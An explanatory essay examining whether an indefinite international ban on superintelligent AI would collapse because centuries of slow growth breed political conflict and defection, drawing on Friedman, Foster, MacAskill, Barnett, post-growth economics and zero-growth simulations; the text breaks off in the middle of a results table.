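# Slow growth, political stability and the durability of an AI ban

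## What the argument claims

An AI ban is a legal prohibition, agreed among states, on developing AI above a set level of capability. No such ban is in force. Most current proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. Their supporters fear that such systems would escape human control and might kill everyone. The proposals differ on how long a ban should last. A pause has a stated end date or a stated condition for lifting it, while an indefinite ban has neither.

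Some writers on AI policy object that an indefinite ban on advanced AI would not last. They argue that the world would grow slowly for centuries without advanced AI, that slow growth would make its politics worse, and that a government under pressure would eventually break the ban. This objection has little to do with how dangerous superintelligence is, so even someone who fully accepts the danger has to answer it. If it is right, a ban would delay advanced AI and then collapse, at a time when the world is more hostile and worse governed than when the ban began.

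### The four steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. An indefinite ban keeps growth, the yearly rise in real income per person, low for centuries.
2. Low growth makes politics zero-sum (people come to believe that one group's gain is another's loss) and violent, and it costs governments their legitimacy, the acceptance by citizens that they have the right to rule.
3. Governments under that strain defect. They breach the ban openly or in secret, or they formally withdraw from it.
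4. The ban is therefore self-undermining, because its own effects cause it to fail.

The argument requires growth under a ban to be slow in absolute terms, not just slower than it would be with advanced AI. A ban might prevent an enormous AI boom without causing stagnation, because incomes could still rise by 2% a year, as they have in many rich countries for generations. So something other than the ban must be holding growth down (the usual explanations are shrinking populations and ideas that get harder to find), and advanced AI must be the only remedy. This means that other technologies and whatever AI remains legal cannot be enough to make up the difference.

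The claim about politics combines three claims, and one could be true without the others. The economist Benjamin Friedman is the best-known defender of the general idea that rising living standards make societies more open and tolerant. But citizens could come to resent taxes and immigrants without doubting their government's right to rule. The argument requires at least one of the three effects to be strong enough to change what governments do, and to occur in countries that could threaten the ban. A country with no compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) can fall into civil war without endangering the ban at all. The effect must also last, but people whose parents and grandparents lived on flat incomes may have come to expect them.

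A government in trouble at home can borrow, redistribute, repress, or blame foreigners instead of defecting from the ban. It would defect only if it believed that AI would bring growth soon enough to help, and that the gain would be worth the other parties' response, which might range from sanctions to sabotage. It must also have stopped believing, or stopped caring, that superintelligence could kill its own citizens. That last condition is hard to meet in the first decade of a ban, but it may be much easier to meet in the tenth, when nobody alive remembers why the ban was signed.

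If any of these claims is false, the conclusion does not follow. Someone can be fairly confident in each claim and still doubt that all three are true. A person who gives the growth claim an 80% chance, the political claim 80% if growth is low, and the defection claim 80% if politics goes bad should give all three together a chance of about 51%, or 34% if each figure is 70% instead.

Even if the argument is wrong, a ban could still collapse because of a secret project, cheaper chips or an ordinary change of government, though not because of its own effects. Nor would a ban necessarily be pointless if the argument is right, because how fast the damage builds matters about as much as whether it builds. A ban that holds for 150 years before slow growth destroys it has delayed superintelligence by 150 years, which is more than most of its supporters ask for.

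### Stagnation, slumps, inequality and poverty

Everything above turns on stagnation, which means growth near zero that lasts for decades or longer. Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over the periods in question:

| Growth per year | Rise in income over 25 years | Income after 100 years | Income after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 7.2 times the start | 52 times the start |
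| 1% | 28% | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |
| 0.5% | 13% | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.2% | 5% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

At 2% growth a year, people earn about two-thirds more than their parents did at the same age. At 0.2%, they earn 5% more, which hardly anyone would notice. The argument is about growth rates near the lower figure. If a ban left the world growing at 1%, each generation would still be noticeably better off than the last, and it is far from obvious that the predicted political consequences would follow.

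The 25-year column also shows why low growth might make politics zero-sum. Suppose a group that receives a fifth of national income wants the 64% rise that 2% growth would have given everybody. If the economy grows at 0.2% and the population is constant, the group can have that rise only if everyone else ends the 25 years almost 10% poorer. At 2% growth, it could have the same rise without making anyone else poorer. In a stagnant economy, people would therefore be roughly right to believe that others' gains come at their expense.

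A slump, by contrast, is a fall in income over months or years. If a country's income drops by 10% and then grows at 2% a year, it recovers in a little over five years, and after two centuries its people are about 47 times as rich as before the slump. The country growing at 0.2% has no recession in that time and ends up 1.5 times as rich. The slump brings layoffs, bank failures and broken expectations within a single term of office, while stagnation may bring none of these. Research on elections or unrest after financial crises is evidence about sudden loss, so it bears on the argument only if slow disappointment affects people in a similar way.

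Slow growth is also often confused with inequality, which describes how income is divided at a given moment and can widen in a booming economy or hold steady in a stagnant one. If voters turn against their governments while growth is weak and inequality is widening, either could be the cause. An AI ban might slow growth but limit inequality, since it would block a technology that many people expect to concentrate wealth.

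A rich country can stagnate for a century and stay rich, since stagnation means only that income stops growing. Frequent civil wars in poor countries are therefore weaker evidence that stagnation under a ban would cause instability, because the states most able to build superintelligence would enter the ban with high incomes, functioning tax systems and strong police forces.

No rich industrial society has gone centuries without sustained growth in income per person, because such growth began only about two centuries ago. Growth was near zero for long periods before that, but in societies that were poor, mostly agrarian and seldom democratic. Modern episodes of weak growth have occurred in rich industrial societies, but they have lasted only years or decades. Both sides therefore have to extrapolate when they apply this evidence to a ban lasting centuries.

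### What is on the table, and for how long

The argument has most force against bans that are meant to last forever, and several of the best-known proposals are not.

The clearest example of a pause is Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project released in July 2026 as a recommendation for governments. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. No government has adopted the plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A ten-year delay is too short for the argument to apply. If growth were 0.2% a year instead of 2%, income after a decade would be 2% higher than at the start instead of 22%. That loss would be painful, but it is well within the range that modern governments have survived.

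Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a longer pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt AI progress until superintelligence can be developed safely, which they put at "potentially decades". The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Some models already released by 2025 exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI.

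The growth claim applies most strongly to this proposal, because it stops AI well short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that it gives up beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Over thirty years under the proposal, annual growth of 0.2% would raise incomes by 6%, compared with 81% at 2% growth. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and the text is still a draft.

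The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is harder to classify. The one-sentence statement, released by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the results controllable, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people had signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It is a pause by the definitions used here, because it states two conditions for lifting the prohibition. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, insists that it is "not a call for a temporary pause". The signatory has a point, because scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe, and a public that has lived without it for fifty years may see no reason to want it. If the conditions are never met, the pause works exactly like an indefinite ban,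 and the argument applies to it in full. The statement is an open letter and binds no one.

Some campaigners reject pauses outright. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti argues that merely slowing the path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. Miotti founded ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the bill Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

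ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets no end date for its ban on superintelligence and no condition for lifting it. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Deliberately or recklessly developing such a system would carry a sentence of up to life in prison, and companies would face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A separate offence covers automating AI research. The bill applies only to activity in the United Kingdom, but it would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide treaty with the same aim. The law alone would not be an AI ban in the sense used here, since no other state would be party to it. The treaty would be such a ban, and the draft does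 not require the treaty to expire.

The bill is unlikely to pass, as bills from individual MPs rarely become law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and that the government said it was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to go much further without government support. At the end of November, Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact" that does not prohibit superintelligence. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would be agreed through the G20 and cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks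 and public benefit.

The American legislation combines both kinds of measure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a ban on superintelligence with no end date and a separate pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has safety rules and a review process in place. The bill would also make it American policy to pursue agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

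The growth lost to the permanent part of the ban depends on a definition that changed within three weeks. The first summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release at introduction, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that did ordinary office work about as well as the people it replaced could be permanently illegal under the earlier wording, but might become legal after the pause under the later one. Much of the economic gain from AI could come from such systems.

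Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the two versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, had not left committee in December 2026. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Landes also reports that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, which may improve the odds of a hearing. President Trump, who has dismissed the idea of guardrails for AI, could still veto the bill.

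Landes also notes that undoing a law described as permanent would take another act of Congress. That is a real obstacle, but legislatures overcome it all the time. Under a national ban, the government the argument describes, short of money and losing its voters' trust, could repeal the law instead of building a secret data centre.

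## The case that stagnation would breed conflict and end the ban

The idea that slow growth turns citizens against each other and against their governments comes mainly from *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) by the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman, who was writing about tolerance and democracy rather than an AI ban. The idea that states would break such a ban comes from a 2023 essay by Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. The case against an indefinite ban is strongest when it combines the two ideas, although neither writer did so.

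### How growth keeps rivalry down

In Friedman's account, people judge their incomes by comparing how they live now with how they or their parents used to live, and with how their friends, neighbours and colleagues live. In *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007), Friedman argues that doing well on one comparison partly makes up for doing badly on the other. People who live better than they used to, and who expect this to continue, "attach less urgency to the desire also to live better than others around them". When incomes stop rising, only the comparison with other people remains, and nobody can do better on it unless somebody else does worse. Friedman thinks that much racial and religious discrimination, hostility to immigrants and meanness towards the poor comes from people defending their position relative to others.

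Politically, it matters whether incomes are rising, not how high they are. Poor countries therefore need not reach Western incomes before they democratise. South Korea's democracy followed a quarter-century of rapid growth, with some lag. But wealth does not protect rich countries, including those able to build superintelligence, if growth stalls.

Friedman's thesis also covers roughly the right timescale, because it is about stagnation more than slumps. "This is not a story about business cycles", he said in a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He had in mind people who compare their lives with ten or fifteen years ago, or their house with the one they grew up in. A country growing at 0.2% a year, where each generation lives almost exactly as the last one did, is the sort he was worried about.

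In a magazine review reposted by Equitable Growth as *Review of Ben Friedman's "The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth"*, the economist Brad DeLong compares Friedman's modern society to a bicycle, which is stable while its wheels spin and falls over when they stop. The comparison leaves out one of Friedman's conditions, that growth must reach most people. In 2005 Friedman called the American economy fairly strong but was alarmed that median family income had fallen for five years in a row. By that standard, an AI boom that enriched only the owners of data centres would not promote social peace, while modest but widely shared growth under a ban might help considerably.

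### The American record

Friedman relies mainly on a century and a half of American history, and his favourite test is attitudes to immigrants. A wave of anti-immigrant violence in the 1850s largely subsided during the industrial expansion after the Civil War. Agitation against immigrants returned during the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s.

Growth returned after 1900, and the public began to favor welcoming immigrants and "Americanizing" them. Friedman traces the spread of public high schools to this period, at the start of which only 3% of Americans had a high-school education. It became fashionable to claim the 4th of July as one's birthday, as the jazz musician Louis Armstrong falsely did. The First World War cut this shift short, and Friedman concedes that war can override the effects of growth.

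Two economic downturns followed the First World War. Congress passed the Emergency Quota Act in 1921 and the National Origins Act in 1924, which limited immigration and favoured people from north-western Europe. The Ku Klux Klan reached the height of its influence in the same years, and was also strong outside the South, in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Chicago and Indianapolis.

Congress abolished the quotas in 1965, in the middle of what Friedman calls the longest sustained expansion in the country's history. He counts the years from the oil shocks of the 1970s to the early 1990s as a period of retreat. It ended with Proposition 187, a California ballot measure to deny public services to illegal immigrants, and with efforts in Florida and Texas to withhold benefits even from legal ones. During the boom of the late 1990s, Pat Buchanan, who sought the presidency on an openly anti-immigrant platform,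 found so little support among Republicans that he left the party before the 2000 primaries. Incomes stagnated again after 2000, and by 2007 immigration was once more a bitter issue.

Friedman calls the 1930s the outstanding exception to this pattern. Incomes collapsed and everyone knew they were not getting ahead, yet the United States became more generous and inclusive under the New Deal. Friedman tentatively suggests that the distress was so severe and widespread that "the sense of being in the same sinking ship together" overcame the usual rivalry. DeLong's explanation, which he admits is only a guess, is that the Depression ruined enough of the Protestant middle class to convince it that it shared interests with immigrant and non-white workers. He thinks Friedman does not really know either.

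If either explanation is right, a worldwide ban might produce some of the same solidarity, since every country would be missing the same boom. But the Depression was a sudden and obvious shock. Under a ban, people would miss out on income they had never had, and it is hard to feel part of a shared crisis when conditions are not getting worse.

A defender of Friedman could exclude the 1930s because the Depression was a slump and his thesis concerns longer periods, but the same reasoning would exclude several of his best cases. The quota laws of the 1920s followed two short downturns. The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and came to power only after the Depression had hit Germany, which Friedman says suffered more than any other European country. According to a calculation that Friedman's book takes from the economist Alberto Alesina and others, and that DeLong repeats, income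 per person in an average country in the late twentieth century fell by 1.4% in the year of a military coup and rose by 2.7% in a year with no major transfer of power. That fall also took place within a single year, and political turmoil may have caused some of it.

Excluding slumps, the American evidence on the effects of stagnation comes mainly from the 1880s and 1890s and the two decades after the oil shocks. Immigrants were treated badly in both periods, but neither period brought down the government. Neither lasted much longer than one generation, so they provide little evidence about what would happen in the fifth or tenth generation of stagnation.

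Friedman also finds the pattern in Europe. Britain opened its universities and civil service to non-Anglicans in the 1870s and reformed its race relations in the 1960s, both periods of growth. He claims only a predominant tendency and lists exceptions there too, such as Bismarck's social insurance in the 1880s and the ambitious French labour reforms of the 1930s. In 2005 he predicted that if China kept up its growth, his audience would see the beginnings of political liberalisation there within their lifetimes. China has grown a great deal since but so far remains a one-party state. This counts against the claim that growth makes societies more open, but it does not test the claim that stagnation makes them less open.

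Reviewers mostly objected to how Friedman judges moral progress. In a review also titled *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, the policy writer Will Wilkinson calls the book "magnificent and flawed". He complains that Friedman starts with a broad Enlightenment idea of moral progress and shifts, without saying so, to a rather parochial American ideal of the welfare state. Readers then end up arguing with Friedman about whether his examples support his thesis or undermine it.

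The economist Peter J. Hill (2006), in another review titled *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, objects that Friedman treats a society as more open when its government redistributes more income, grants more entitlements or runs more affirmative action. Friedman therefore counts the American welfare reform of 1996 as a step backwards, while Hill sees it as a serious attempt to fix a system that discouraged work and marriage. Hill also thinks Friedman acknowledges too many exceptions in Britain, France and Germany without explaining them.

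These are fair objections to the book, but they do less damage to the argument about a ban, because a ban isn't affected by whether a stagnant country cuts its welfare budget. Without the disputed social programmes, Friedman's evidence still includes the quota laws, the Klan and the Nazis, which are the events that should worry a supporter of a ban. A bigger difficulty is that this evidence is all historical narrative, in which growth and tolerance moved together more often than not. Researchers need statistical tests on many people and countries to know whether one causes the other.

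### Living with fixed output

The societies Friedman studied had known growth and lost it, but a ban that lasted centuries would produce people who had never known it. The best-known account of how such people think is the anthropologist George Foster's 1965 article *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good*, which drew on his fieldwork in Tzintzuntzan, a pottery-making village in Michoacán, Mexico.

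Foster argued that peasants behave as if every good thing, including land, wealth, health, love, honour and safety, exists in a fixed quantity that is always too small and that nobody can increase. On this view, a family can get ahead only at the expense of others, even if nobody can tell who has lost. He thought this was close to the truth for land and crops. If ten households live on a harvest of 100 sacks of maize and one household raises its share from 10 sacks to 13, the other nine are left with about 9.7 each.

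Foster used this idea to explain much of the villagers' behaviour. Families hid their prosperity. Neighbours gossiped about anyone who seemed to be doing well, and those who had plainly prospered were expected to spend heavily on religious festivals, which brought them back down to the common level. Few people wanted to be leaders. Villagers attributed new wealth to buried treasure or wages earned in the United States, since money from outside had not been taken from anyone in the village. Foster did not claim that villagers would put the principle into words, and he expected it to fade once they had a real chance to gain from their own initiative. Other anthropologists have disputed how well his account describes peasants in general.

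Foster's work helps to answer the objection that people would get used to slow growth under a ban. Friedman himself quotes Adam Smith's view that everyone sooner or later adapts to a permanent situation and returns to a natural state of tranquillity. If resentment comes from disappointed hopes, it should die out with the generation that remembers growth. But in Friedman's account, resentment does not depend on disappointment. Growth gives people a satisfaction that distracts them from their rank, and people who have never had that satisfaction will still care about rank. Foster's villagers had adapted to fixed output, and suspicion of their neighbours was part of the adaptation.

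The villagers of Tzintzuntzan were not in revolt, though. Out of envy, they punished anyone who pulled ahead, which kept people in line. Stagnant states that thought in the same way might watch each other jealously and punish the first to build a forbidden data centre, which would strengthen the ban. But a poor village is very different from a world of rich states with armies, so I would not rely much on the comparison in either direction.

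### The climber on the cliff

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, gives a different reason to fear stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff face, according to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason. A climber who stops will tire and fall, but one who keeps going will eventually reach the safety of the summit. MacAskill thinks stagnation may be "one of the biggest sources of risk of extinction or permanent civilizational collapse".

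A civilisation that stops inventing keeps the dangerous technologies it already has. It still has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens, but it never develops the defences that would make them manageable. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, argues that humanity would be stuck at a high level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster destroyed it. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand each year, civilisation would have an 82% chance of lasting two centuries and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

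MacAskill expects stagnation because falling birth rates lead to fewer researchers and new ideas are getting harder to find. He compares this to a world in which all new technology comes from Switzerland. Progress there would be very slow, and he thinks it would be similarly slow in a smaller world that has already made the easy discoveries.

MacAskill counts a hostile superintelligence among the things that could end civilisation, and a benign one among the things that could rescue it from stagnation. An AI ban therefore removes one threat to civilisation and one route out of stagnation. It leaves other routes, such as biotechnology, which he suggests might improve people's mental capacities. His argument is a good reason not to accept permanent stagnation, but it does not settle which route to take.

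MacAskill makes centuries of stagnation sound both likely and dangerous, but his argument does not show that a ban would fail because countries defected from it. The danger he describes is that a war or a plague would cause civilization to collapse. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories and the governments that had signed the ban would also remove the means of breaking it.

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) doubts that stagnation is "likely". He argues that MacAskill treats economic models as if they were forecasts. MacAskill relies on the Stanford economist Chad Jones, and Schliesser quotes Jones's warning that his results "are not a forecast". Jones says his model could prove wrong if automation and AI make research more productive, if medicine reduces deaths so far that the population grows despite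 low fertility, or if groups that have many children come to make up more of the population.

Schliesser adds that MacAskill says almost nothing about institutions and overlooks the gains from educating most of the world's people to Swiss standards. In models like Jones's, the boost from better schooling eventually runs out, but that could take a very long time because so many people still lack good schooling. Schliesser also sees no reason why the next great rise in productivity should have the same causes as the last one. Small errors in a model grow as economists run it further into the future, so a projection for the year 2300 deserves very little trust.

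A supporter of the ban can use all of this, because the claim that a ban means centuries of stagnation rests on similar projections. But the first way out on Jones's list is AI, which a strict ban would prohibit.

*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a co-written attack on MacAskill's book published on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, describes the word "stagnation" as a rhetorical trick that makes any economy without growth sound like a failure. It points out that ecological economists think of a steady state as a balance in which plenty of things still change. The two critics favour moratoriums on dangerous technologies and cite the conventions against biological and chemical weapons as precedents. They may be right that a steady state could be a decent way to live, but Friedman worries that voters would not experience it that way, and the critics' only answer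 is the hope that people's values will change.

### The prize for breaking the ban

A government that broke the ban and was the only one to build advanced AI would become extremely rich, "perhaps even richer than the entire rest of the world combined within a decade", according to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023). Barnett defines advanced AI as systems that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual work. He bases this claim on the many models of economic growth that imply such systems would vastly expand the supply of labour.

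A large state could come to dominate the others with much slower growth than a small one would need. If everyone else's output stood still, a country that produced 5% of the world's output would have to grow by about 34% a year to overtake the rest combined in ten years, which no large economy has come close to doing. A country that produced a quarter would need about 12% a year, not far above what China managed in its fastest decades.

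Barnett then points to tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would all collect more revenue if every country kept taxes on capital high. But any country that sets a low rate attracts capital from the others, and repeated international efforts have failed to stop this. Breaking an AI ban would bring a much greater reward than becoming a tax haven, so Barnett sees little hope that states could enforce a ban for long.

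The comparison with tax havens has force, but in some ways it makes Barnett's case look stronger than it is. Countries put up with tax havens, which cost them some revenue. People who believed in the ban would think a state building superintelligence was putting their lives at risk, and they would have reason to do much more than complain. A haven also risks nothing by cutting its taxes, whereas a government that builds a dangerous AI endangers its own citizens first. And a haven needs only a new law, while an AI project needs compute, which other states can look for. Barnett responds to this last point that the compute required will keep shrinking as chips and algorithms improve, until an illegal project is cheap and easy to hide.

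He concludes that a ban would probably fail within a few decades unless an extremely intrusive world government enforced it. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and freely shared ideas, so stopping them means policing speech. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would already restrict such research.) He illustrates how far this might go with a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and "freedom officers" watch the feeds. Bringing unwilling countries into the system might even take a war.

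He also expects the harm to outlast the ban. Germans had a fairly uniform political culture before the country was divided, and people in the east are still more likely to vote for socialist politicians decades after the Berlin Wall fell. A population raised under global surveillance might likewise keep its habits of distrust and corruption after the surveillance stopped.

Barnett calls the police-state conclusion uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He agrees that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thinks the evidence for such a catastrophe is weak. Some of his opposition to a ban comes from that judgment, which a supporter of the ban will not share, though the argument about enforcement does not depend on it.

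One commenter replied that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. This is reassuring about tyranny, as the commenter intended, but it also amounts to agreeing with Barnett that the ban would fail.

### Motive and opportunity

None of these writers argues that stagnation would breed conflict and that the conflict would end an AI ban. Friedman and Foster describe how stagnation affects people but don't discuss AI treaties. MacAskill discusses a long stagnation, but the danger he fears from it is catastrophe rather than states breaking a ban. Barnett argues that states would break the ban because the gains from doing so would be enormous, and that temptation would exist from the first day, in good times as well as bad. He treats lost prosperity as a cost of the ban, not as a cause of unrest. He also remarks that after centuries under a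 stable world government, people might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable, which is close to the opposite of Friedman's view.

The argument needs both halves, because stagnation matters only if neither the gains from superintelligence nor the fear of breaking the ban is enough to decide what governments do. If the gains alone were enough to make a government break the ban, it would fail however fast the world was growing, and its own effects would not be the cause. If fear of superintelligence and of punishment were enough to hold every government back, weak enforcement would not matter.

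Let G be the value a government places on what AI would bring it, and L the loss it expects from breaking the ban, including sanctions, sabotage and the chance that the AI kills the country's own citizens. The government complies while G is smaller than L. Stagnation adds S, the extra value of growth to a government that has lost its voters' trust, so the government now defects if G + S is greater than L. If L is 100 and S is 20, stagnation changes the decision only when G is between 80 and 100, because a government with a lower G complies either way and one with a higher G defects either way.

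That range looks narrow, but stagnation may widen it by also lowering L, because suspicious, inward-looking states would find it harder to agree on sanctions. Extra growth is also worth more to a stagnant country. A country growing at 2% a year doubles its income in 35 years without any forbidden technology, while one growing at 0.2% takes almost 350.

The ban also needs to fail only once, so even a mere tendency of the kind Friedman claims could be enough to end it. Suppose ten states could build superintelligence, and each had a 2% chance per decade of stagnation of getting a government willing and able to break the ban. If those chances were independent, the ban would have about a 13% chance of surviving a century. The 2% is invented, and defenders of a ban would say that the other nine states would stop the tenth. Still, the calculation shows how little political decay the argument requires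 if enforcement is as weak as Barnett believes.

The weakest step in this argument is from public anger to the end of the ban. In most of Friedman's American examples, people who were not getting ahead demanded more restrictions, such as quotas, exclusions and protection from competitors. A ban on machines that could take their jobs would be a similar restriction. Barnett himself names fear of losing jobs to AI as a reason why a temporary pause might become permanent. For a stagnant country to threaten the ban, its resentment would have to turn into aggression abroad, as it did in Japan, where falling incomes in the 1930s helped to replace a constitutional government with a military dictatorship that invaded China and then attacked Britain and the United States. America in the 1920s restricted immigration instead, and Friedman's mechanism does not predict which course a stagnating power would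 take.

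## The case that a ban could last

Defenders of an indefinite ban need to refute only one step of the argument against it. Post-growth economists deny that a society without growth must become unstable. A group of philosophers has used game theory to argue that a government may do better by keeping a ban than by breaking it. Other supporters of a ban want a temporary one, which would not have to last for centuries, and some expect unrest over AI to lead governments to ban it. Many of these writers were writing about climate change or unemployment, so their arguments need some adapting to apply here.

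### Work, debt and welfare without growth

Post-growth economists study how people in rich countries could live well if output stopped rising, mostly because they doubt that the environment can bear endless growth. Two of the best known are Tim Jackson of the University of Surrey and Peter Victor of York University in Canada. Both contributed to *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field.

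The review agrees with Friedman that an end to growth in today's economies can cause unemployment, inequality and mounting debt, which are linked to social instability. It also accepts that growth has helped governments to appease groups competing over income and became a core part of state legitimacy. But it attributes these problems to institutions that assume growth, and governments can change institutions. Governments began measuring total output closely to manage production during the Depression and the Second World War, and growth became an entrenched target only in the Cold War. Earlier states had kept their citizens' loyalty without promising them higher incomes, although few of those states were democracies with pensions to pay.

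Jobs are the easiest example. If workers produce 1% more per hour each year and total output stays flat, a country needs 26% fewer hours of work after thirty years. Either about a quarter of the jobs disappear or everybody works shorter hours. Post-growth economists want a shorter working week, and many also want the state to guarantee a job to anyone who needs one.

Debt is a harder problem without growth, because borrowers usually count on rising incomes to pay the interest. In some models, lenders can still charge interest if they pass all their profits on to households. But Kallis and colleagues cite a study of ten historical cases in which interest-bearing loans caused problems in economies with little or no growth, and societies occasionally dealt with these problems by cancelling debts or banning compound interest.

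Welfare states also rely on growing tax revenue. In July 2025 CUSP, a research centre that Jackson directs, published a paper on how slower growth may force rich countries to choose between austerity and rising debt. The paper also covers how more flexible monetary and fiscal policy could ease that choice. Inequality may get worse too. The economist Thomas Piketty argues that wealth-holders can take a growing share of income when growth falls below the return on capital, which has historically been around 5%. Post-growth economists would respond with wealth taxes, worker ownership and free basic services.

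Victor has tested some of these ideas in computer models of Canada. According to Common Dreams (2009), an early run ended in instability, high unemployment and rising poverty, but the results changed dramatically when he altered the savings rate, investment or the length of the working week. He and Jackson later built LowGrow SFC, which simulates Canada until 2065, and another team built Eurogreen, which simulates France until 2050. In both models, shorter hours and a shift towards labour-intensive work kept people employed without growth. Extra welfare payments reduced inequality in the Canadian model, and a job guarantee did so in the French one. Public debt rose, though not to unsustainable levels, and household debt fell.

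In these scenarios, shorter hours are painless because productivity keeps rising and people can take the gains as free time, but the argument against an AI ban rests on productivity stalling. Nobody would then lose a job to rising productivity, but every hour cut from the working week would mean losing an hour's output. Politicians could offer voters neither more money nor more leisure, which is a much worse bargain than the one Jackson and Victor have in mind.

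Dave Rollo, writing for the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, blames the pursuit of growth for the reckless way companies develop AI in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026). If he is right, a society that stopped needing growth would also have less reason to break the ban. But it would have to change its institutions first, and a ban imposed on today's economies would take effect before that happened.

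### Two simulated economies

Two studies come closer to the situation under a ban, because they set productivity growth to zero. The earlier, Adam Barrett's *Stability of zero-growth economics analysed with a Minskyan model* (2017), builds on the work of the economist Hyman Minsky, who thought that capitalist economies produce their own crises because firms borrow too much in good times.

In the model, firms invest whatever is left after paying wages and interest, plus any new borrowing. Wages rise faster when more people have jobs. Firms adjust their debts towards a target that rises with growth and profits. Barrett ran the model with productivity growth of 2% a year and again with none, keeping the population constant both times. He counted a run as a crisis if firms paid off debt so fast that investment turned negative.

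Whether the simulated economies survived depended much more on how firms borrowed than on whether productivity grew. When firms adjusted their debts over about four years, both the growing economy and the stagnant one survived for 250 simulated years. When they adjusted over about two years, the growing economy had a crisis and the stagnant one did not. With still faster adjustment both collapsed, but both survived again when firms' debt targets reacted less strongly to growth and profits.

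This came with less secure jobs for workers in the stagnant economy. When Barrett let productivity growth vary randomly around zero, employment in one run fell to almost 60% of the workforce, much worse than in the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. In another run, growth stopped suddenly after fifty years and employment fell to 86% before recovering. When growth was phased out over a decade instead, employment still fell to 88%. These runs were stable by Barrett's definition, but job losses on this scale might have destabilised a government in office at the time.

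In Barrett's equations, workers did receive a larger share of output when the economy stopped growing, about 74% compared with 70% under growth, for the first set of debt habits he tried. Firms in a stagnant economy only have to replace worn-out machines, so they need less profit for investment. But on average, that investment leaves nothing for their owners. Some of the richest people in the country would therefore have a strong interest in ending the stagnation, and they are usually better than most at getting a government's attention.

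The result also depends on how firms behave. In the older model that Barrett adapted, firms based their investment only on profits and ignored their debts, and that model became unstable when productivity growth fell to zero.

Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, simulated individual households, firms and banks instead of whole sectors. In the model, households look for work and shop around for cheap goods, firms set prices and can go bankrupt, and banks lend less after losses. They compared 2% growth with zero growth, in each case with firms that had either a low or a high appetite for debt. They ran each combination a hundred times, and each run produced a century of results.

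In most years the stagnant economies did better. Growth varied less, unemployment was lower and steadier, workers got a larger share of output and firms owed less. Barrett's earlier model gave the opposite result on the steadiness of jobs, so neither result on that point is very reliable.

Crises were the exception. Terry-Doyle and Barrett defined a crisis as a period in which output shrinks by more than 3%, and measured its severity by the output lost beyond that threshold.

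| Scenario | Chance of a crisis in a given year | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, low appetite for debt | 0.15% | 0.69% |
| 2% growth, high appetite for debt | 0.46% | 1.08% |
| Zero growth, low appetite for debt | 0.74% | 2.75% |
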